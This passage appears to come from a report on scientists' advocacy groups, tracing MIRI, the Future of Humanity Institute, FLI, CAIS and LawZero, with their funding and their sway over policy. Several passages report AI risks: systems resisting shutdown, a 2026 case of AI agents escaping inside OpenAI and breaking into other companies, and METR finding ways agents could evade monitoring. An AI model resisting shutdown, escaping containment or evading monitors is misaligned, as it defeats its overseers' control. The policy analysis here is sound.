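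The loss of trust was two to three times larger among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone than among those who were sure it had. A group already known for campaigning might therefore lose little trust by making one more statement, since some of the people who would have objected will already have stopped listening. Every organisation in the table is less famous than *Nature*, so their statements may also do less damage to trust in scientists in general. Nobody yet knows how long such effects last, because Zhang questioned each person only once.

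*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists highest for competence and lowest for openness. While 78 percent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 42 percent thought they paid attention to other people's views. In most countries, most people wanted scientists to take more part in policymaking. Americans who called themselves liberal trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but in most countries the researchers found no clear link between politics and trust.

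These findings complicate Kelly Moore's argument that activism helped to weaken scientists' authority. Moore contrasts 1960, when *Time* made American scientists its "Men of the Year", with 1970, when *The Nation* described science as a "war/space machine". Scientists can lose the power to make unchallenged claims and still have most people's trust, and that seems to be roughly their position now. But people who tell a survey that scientists should help to make policy won't necessarily believe a particular group of scientists about missile defence.

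None of the three studies tested an advocacy organisation or looked separately at officials, whose opinion often matters most to such organisations. To judge credibility with officials, it is more useful to look at who relies on an organisation's work. The best example comes from Cornell, where physicists and political scientists who opposed the Vietnam War published a study of the American bombing campaign in 1972. Evangelista reports that American military academies were still assigning it well into this century. The researchers' politics were known, but they had used open sources that anyone could check.

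### What usually happened, and when it didn't

With only ten cases, a pattern found in most of them may rest on six or seven and could be partly due to chance.

An organisation close to collapse usually recovered because someone energetic and well connected took it over, as happened at the federation, the *Bulletin* and the doctors' organisation. Pugwash was rescued when a foundation changed its mind. The Council for Responsible Genetics had devoted people but no new money, and it did not survive.

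Scientists had their clearest influence when they brought a specific proposal to officials who already had a decision to make. NIH needed rules for recombinant DNA, the Atomic Energy Commission needed a cooling standard it could defend, and the two superpowers needed a way to measure underground explosions. General warnings changed public debate more than official decisions. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the main exception, because no government had a decision to make about one when the doctors proposed their campaign in 2005.

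Money helped these organisations survive more than it increased their influence. Pugwash and the federation did their most important work on budgets a modern foundation would consider tiny, and neither has matched it since, although the federation is now far richer. But a long campaign in Congress needs paid staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists used a $15,000 grant from Ploughshares to bring people harmed by nuclear weapons production and testing to Washington, but volunteers alone could hardly have kept up its campaign for compensation between visits.

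Influence also tended to come early. The atomic scientists got civilian control within a year, the biologists had federal rules within two, and the union helped change the reactor standard within five. A new organisation has a fresh subject and founders whom officials want to meet. But two older organisations had influence by bringing people together around a new idea. The federation was 46 years old when it helped organise the workshop that led to the uranium deal with Russia, and the doctors' international federation was 36 when governments adopted the ban treaty.

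Organisations that went quiet could often be revived, because a known name and a body of published work are useful to newcomers. Doctors revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, and young scientists restarted Science for the People after 2014. Nobody has yet revived Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, although the risk that led to its creation, a false warning of nuclear attack, remains.

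## The first AI risk institutes

The two oldest organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford University in 2005 and closed in April 2024. Most of their founders were not established AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started MIRI, was about 20 and self-taught, with no degree. Nick Bostrom, who started the Oxford institute, was a philosopher, though he had also studied AI and computational neuroscience.

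Unlike the atomic scientists of 1945, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about a machine that did not exist, and most people who worked on AI saw little reason to listen. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that many of the topics he and his Oxford colleagues studied once met "sneers of derision", and that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. The Oxford researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences, which he thinks helped to make the subject credible. Yudkowsky's reputation changed more slowly. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times profile (2025), describes him as having spent two decades as Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher". Being outsiders gave the founders some freedom, because they had no careers in AI research to lose. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility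 had risked their careers by criticising the programmes that paid for their field.

### From building superintelligence to mathematics

MIRI was originally called the Singularity Institute, and its purpose was to build machine superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. It now wants to ban building one. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky set out to create a superintelligence in 2000, realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and realised in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard.

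He and his colleagues then worked on what people now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They treated it largely as a branch of mathematics, since there were no advanced systems to experiment on. One of their problems was how to design a system that pursues a goal but lets people switch it off. Such a system has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Rewarding it for being switched off might lead it to provoke people into switching it off.

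This work cost little at first. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that its summer fundraiser had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, its largest total up to then. Much bigger gifts followed, many of them from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000, including the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and anonymous Ethereum investors who gave in 2017, 2018 and 2021. MIRI's spending reached $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

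By then MIRI's leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that his pessimism has not changed since, although the date of the announcement suggested a joke. MIRI (2024) reported a new strategy and several new teams. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) explains the urgency by saying that MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

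MIRI's leaders gave up their own method of solving the problem they had worked on since 2003, but they kept working on the problem. Few organisations give up their method while they can still afford to continue with it. The change was too deliberate to count as mission drift, and money does not explain it, since MIRI (2025) admitted that it did not know how many past funders would also pay for communications and policy work.

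### A book and a call to stop

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. In their view, training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants to succeed, and it may end up wanting something its makers didn't intend. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and had children, but people crave ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and could defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

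Kraus, reviewing the book for the website Lawfare, found it vivid but unproven. He argues that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, run tests and make changes, whereas AI companies can do all three. He adds that people might also use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Much of the disagreement depends on whether there is a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and the first system that could kill everyone. If progress is gradual, lessons from each generation should mostly carry over to the next, but after a sharp break, methods that had always worked could fail on that first dangerous system. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares give no clear reason to expect a break, though he says even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

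Kraus also found it implausible that society would overlook an AI system causing as much trouble as the one in the book's fictional takeover. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were breaking into other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. These events gave each side some support, since containment was as weak as the book had supposed, but people did find out what had happened and that AI was responsible.

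*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, though MIRI concedes that reviews were polarised. People who agree on little else endorsed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The endorsement that best supports the book's credibility comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In a comment on the book's website, on the page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he says he is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction but thinks the proposals deserve serious consideration.

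MIRI also gained access to policymakers. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee in late 2025, and one of its researchers was invited to brief the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers on how to verify an AI agreement. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, and in January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. No government has adopted the halt, so the evidence for influence is strongest on public debate, which AI researchers' own open letters of 2023 and 2025 also influenced.

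### MIRI's money and staff in 2026

MIRI shifted its spending from research to outreach while drawing down its savings. Its *Financial Statements* show that net assets fell from $19.7 million at the start of 2024 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million and received less than $600,000 in gifts and grants, with most of the rest of its income coming from investments. In 2025 it spent $7.7 million against an income of $4.6 million. Research cost almost twice as much as outreach in 2024, but in 2025 outreach cost more than twice as much as research ($3.8 million against $1.8 million). Advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,000. In the notes to its 2025 accounts, MIRI still states that it pursues its aims by studying the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", which does not reflect the shift to outreach.

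In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund raised to $3.4 million. More than half the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

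Moskovitz's gift is larger than the $8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2026, which makes him the closest it has to a patron. He gave it after MIRI had announced its programme, so the gift did not prompt the change of direction. His influence will be easier to judge when MIRI runs low on money and has to ask for more.

MIRI began 2026 with about seven people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to hire more. A second team works on the details of a halt, such as how inspectors could check what AI chips are doing. A little alignment research continues. During the year MIRI started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and published policy memos, including a collection of Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI. In October Soares repeated the call for governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI and focus on narrow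 uses such as cancer research. He also said he had not paid into his pension for ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026).

Soares and Bourgon run an organisation that Yudkowsky founded, so part of the succession has already happened. But Yudkowsky is still largely the public face of the cause. An essay by critics, reproduced in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, complains that the AI safety community has no single argument to answer but "does have a central figure", and names Yudkowsky.

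### An institute inside a philosophy faculty

Bostrom's institute began with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005 for research on the future. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and three researchers for three years. They needed more money and had to take on other work to get it. In the early years they wrote a great deal about the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union funding, and later they studied risk models for an insurance company. Sandberg acknowledges that some of this work had little to do with the questions they cared about most.

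AI became the main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and far larger grants followed. Sandberg gives these figures:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
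| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, an insurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The last grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which the institute belonged. Oxford Martin School (2018) described it as a donation of "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million paid at once and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. The money was therefore useful only if the faculty let the institute hire. The institute grew to about 40 people just before the pandemic, but in 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the grant remained unspent.

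### Two accounts of the closure

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He and his colleagues invented a joke unit, the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The university has said much less about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly reviews how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after such a review. The spokesperson recognised the institute's "important contribution" and predicted that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue the work. Bostrom says officials told him privately that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

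*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by Ough, is the best independent account, though the magazine that published it has received money from Open Philanthropy. Former staff told Ough that the freeze was meant to throttle them. But one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. A former assistant director thought the philosophers measured success by papers in prestigious journals, while the institute measured it by ideas that might improve the world. The institute got Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to grant the institute more autonomy, and the request was badly received. In 2021 the head of the institute's training programme resigned, writing that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research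 ahead of relations with the university.

In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, gave prominence to the scandal and to Émile Torres's attack on the institute's ideas. The scandal cannot explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. It may have made the institute harder to rescue, although Bostrom says the university denied that the scandal played any part in the closure.

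Sandberg accepts some of the blame, writing that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics, and he seems to be right. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory is usually about money, but the institute also needed the faculty's permission to hire and to accept grants, which it could not get elsewhere. Its leaders focused mostly on research and let their relationship with the faculty deteriorate. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional body in the same faculty, outlasted it.

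### What the two institutes passed on

The Future of Humanity Institute trained people and then lost most of them, partly by design. Its contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered to extend only about 30 percent of them. Jan Leike, who worked there early in his career, helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. Toby Ord stayed in Oxford and works on AI governance at the school founded with Martin's money. Others went into government and think tanks.

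The Future of Humanity Institute's largest team left in 2021, before the institute closed, to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. The team already had its own leader and programme, much like the privacy project that outlived Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge. AI Impacts, which surveys experts on the future of AI, began with researchers at Oxford, and MIRI's accounts now include a small fund for it. A blog that the institute started in 2006 led to LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's ideas reached much of their audience.

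The Future of Humanity Institute's ideas spread further than its staff did. By 2001 Bostrom was writing about "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and the institute turned it into a field of research. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord's book on the subject at the United Nations. In its closing statement, the institute also claims it helped start the fields of AI alignment and AI governance. Sandberg is more modest, saying that outside associates often did most of the work of building a field.

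MIRI, by contrast, still has its name, its founder and more money than ever. It has largely given up the mathematical research programme it followed for two decades, but its warning about AI risk has lasted much better.

An idea can also spread to people who draw a different conclusion from it. Demis Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's first AI conference in 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind. Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and then helped found OpenAI. Both men took the danger seriously and decided to build the technology anyway. The early warnings may have made their companies more careful, or may only have persuaded ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and worth building first. MIRI now wants governments to stop those companies from building superintelligence.

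## AI researchers' public warnings and the groups behind them

Yudkowsky and Bostrom warned about AI from outside the field. Since 2015, many of the field's own leaders have given similar warnings, mostly through organisations that other people run. The largest, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), collects their signatures on open letters. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research and lobbies for laws. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together, and LawZero is trying to build a safer kind of AI.

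### From Puerto Rico to the pause letter

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student who later worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. None was then a well-known AI researcher, so they needed the public support of people who were. In January 2015 they held a private conference in Puerto Rico for university and company researchers, along with people such as Bostrom. The participants then signed an open letter in favour of research on making AI safe and beneficial, which few people in the field had reason to refuse. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for what FLI describes on its *Finances* page as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

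In January 2017 FLI brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The attendees adopted the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of them supported. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman both signed. The biologists' main funder had turned their statement into rules the day after they agreed on it, but AI researchers had no such funder, and many worked for companies that could ignore the principles without penalty. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a non-binding resolution.

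On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a much more demanding letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (who wrote the standard textbook on AI) and Musk, and eventually numbered more than 30,000. FLI had to remove false names that pranksters had added to the early list. No laboratory paused, and Musk had registered a rival company, xAI, two weeks before the letter.

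### Twenty-two words on extinction

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in San Francisco in 2022. In May 2023 it published a 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely, signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei. The three company heads had not signed the pause letter, but the new statement did not commit them to any action.

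That November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety advocates inside government and companies with gains in this period, including President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's institute for testing models and parts of the European Union's AI Act. It also calls these gains fragile, because Donald Trump rescinded the order and the EU began weakening and delaying its law.

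The letters probably helped get ministers' attention, but ChatGPT had reached the public only months before and would have got it anyway. There is less sign that the letters affected the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the Bletchley summit. Search data are a crude measure, but the pattern differs from that of the nuclear groups, whose general warnings usually changed public debate more than official decisions.

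CAIS's lobbying arm then co-sponsored a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a weaker bill by Wiener, which requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. CAIS can claim some credit for this law because it grew out of the first bill's defeat.

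### Talking to Beijing, and building something else

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Their leading members have included Bengio, Russell and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit organisation, runs them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They cited scientific contacts during the Cold War as a precedent.

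The dialogues closely resemble Pugwash, and they too choose participants whom governments already trust. But Pugwash published general findings without saying who had argued for what, whereas the dialogues issue short statements with the signatories' names attached. This makes the dialogues more useful for publicity and perhaps less useful for trying out a concession.

The Chinese government's public position has moved towards theirs. In November 2026 China's planning agency promised faster legislation on AI, and *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Yao and Zhang have the standing to be heard in Beijing,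 but nobody has shown that the dialogues led to the essay. Chinese officials could also have read about the alarming incidents that American companies disclosed over the summer.

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with about 15 researchers and roughly $30 million from donors including FLI, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. He wants to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It could estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

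LawZero is trying to build a safer version of the technology it warns about, which none of the nuclear groups did. If it succeeds, companies will still have to choose to use its system, and they may prefer agents without restraints. Its funds are also tiny by the industry's standards. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, a thousand times LawZero's funds, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

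### A fortune in joke currency

Until 2021 FLI never took in more than $3.3 million in a year. Then Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, gave it a huge holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that had started as something of a joke and whose makers had sent it to him unasked. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts the gift at $665.8 million. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show what happened to FLI's accounts:

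| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.1 million | $1.7 million | $0.6 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $549.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | –$85.6 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.7 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

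Revenue for 2022 is negative because FLI lost $90 million selling assets that year, after losing $123.6 million the year before. The $379 million of spending also looks odd, since FLI paid only about $2 million in salaries, but most of the money seems to have gone to related bodies. FLI says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025, though it had only $5.1 million of its own at the start of that year. The 2024 filing also lists Tegmark's pay of $457,840 as coming from a related organisation. Such an arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of Buterin's gift is left, though there is nothing improper in it.

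In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5 million on its staff, who now number more than 35. At that rate, even the whole $379 million would last only about eight years without investment gains or new gifts.

Buterin has no say in what FLI does and cannot take the money back. Hardly any of the older organisations had a patron like that. FLI can therefore afford to refuse money from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's company and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which much of the field relied on, has given it only about $1.9 million in all, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* page. FLI has also become a funder itself, paying for the Federation of American Scientists' project on AI and nuclear risk. Its independence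 is not quite complete, though, because Tallinn, one of its five directors and a past donor, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. FLI says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

### FTX, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's shareholders

Cryptocurrency was a less reliable source of money for the rest of the field. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund, which within months committed about $160 million to projects on long-term risks. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's grantees lost money they had planned to spend, and some worried they might have to return what they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers investigated payments of $6.5 million to CAIS.

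That left the field heavily dependent on Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave CAIS more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023. The nuclear groups were in a similar position when MacArthur was their largest funder, but MacArthur had no stake in nuclear weapons, whereas Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Curi (2026) writes in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many top AI executives, "especially at Anthropic".

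These ties will matter more if Anthropic's shares keep rising. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Much of the next decade's money for AI safety may therefore depend on the success of a company that safety groups are supposed to watch. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts that grantees will go easy on Anthropic without being asked. So far the evidence for this is mixed at most. MIRI, for example, still wants governments to stop Anthropic's main line of work, even after Moskovitz's gift.

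### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its third major statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be kept safe and under control, and when the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

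People with such different politics could agree partly because the statement leaves hard questions open, including who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus and how a government would detect a secret project. Russell said in FLI's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, whereas MIRI wants a far stricter halt.

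No government has adopted the prohibition, but the idea has entered electoral politics. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems that improve themselves. The term has also become ambiguous in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so an official might read a ban on superintelligence as covering ordinary AI such as spam filters.

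### Access for companies and for everyone else

Governments mostly invite the companies when they want to discuss AI risk. On 23 September 2026, the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Amodei told the meeting that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Six days later, he joined the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump.

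*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". No scientists' organisation signed it. Independent groups might gain from the outside checks, but the companies will choose the auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

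Trump's statements show how little can be inferred from any one meeting. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the accord. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October a new presidential task force commissioned a report on risks that included losing control of models. In early November Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", but on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Months of disturbing incidents and an approaching election explain these shifts at least as well as anything the safety groups did.

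Scientists outside the AI companies have their best access to governments through the International AI Safety Report, which governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead after the Bletchley summit. About 100 experts worked on the report, which surveys the evidence, and some 30 countries nominated its advisory panel. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and the United States did not endorse the second. Much like the work of an official science adviser, the report contains no policy recommendations, and it has given officials who disagree about policy a common set of facts.

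On 21 September 2026, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models crossed a capability threshold. They cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" as one of their reasons, which is about as direct an acknowledgement as advocates can expect. But the United States and China, which have nearly all the most advanced models, did not sign. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls made at the UN that week and said the situation needed practical solutions.

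Outside evaluators have narrower access that may matter more. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on three weeks that two researchers had spent inside OpenAI examining how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and found that one major type of training run was not monitored at all when they began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This resembles the older cases in which scientists brought a specific finding to somebody who could act on it, except that OpenAI could have refused to let the researchers in.

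FLI has access mostly to state officials, diplomats and the companies it criticises. Five of those companies answered its safety survey in 2025. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. In September FLI and six governments sponsored a forum in New York that called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Two months later, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules but did not decide whether these would be binding. FLI was one of many campaigners on the subject, and the talks had already gone on for 13 years.

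### The industry's money and the safety groups' money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and other investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds. It had more than $100 million to back candidates who opposed strict regulation of AI. Reactor manufacturers had fought the Union of Concerned Scientists at hearings, but none of the nuclear organisations had faced an opponent that spent this much on elections.

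Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on AI and was running for Congress. The group and its rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. These are Sledge's figures from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

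After that the network grew cautious. AI funds put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff revolted. They blame the summer's incidents and an electorate that wanted regulation.

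Safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI, spent $48 million on the same elections, according to figures Curi obtained. Anthropic backs Public First, so the contest was partly between AI companies. It was also partly between OpenAI's president and some of its researchers. Many donors told Curi they mainly wanted to keep industry money from frightening candidates into silence.

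In *Statement*, FLI's response to the November results, Kleinman (2026) said that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had rebuked candidates who took Silicon Valley's money, but he named no races. Voters had many other concerns, and showing that AI decided any race would require a careful comparison of similar districts.

### Capture, exaggeration and the incidents of 2026

Critics have accused the groups of serving the industry almost from the start. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued that talk of extinction would help large companies obtain rules that kept smaller competitors out. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought the California bill, which counts against the idea that they wanted to be regulated. The accusation is stronger against statements that companies could sign without committing to anything, such as the one of May 2023.

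A second version of the charge, concerning people more than rules, is that many safety researchers work for the companies they worry about. Campaigners such as Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which organises protests, think this lets firms advertise their caution while they race ahead. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a METR researcher said, by way of comparison, that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong. Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has also advised Musk's xAI on safety. Insiders can reply that they know things outsiders don't, and the revolt at OpenAI suggests that they have some power over their employers.

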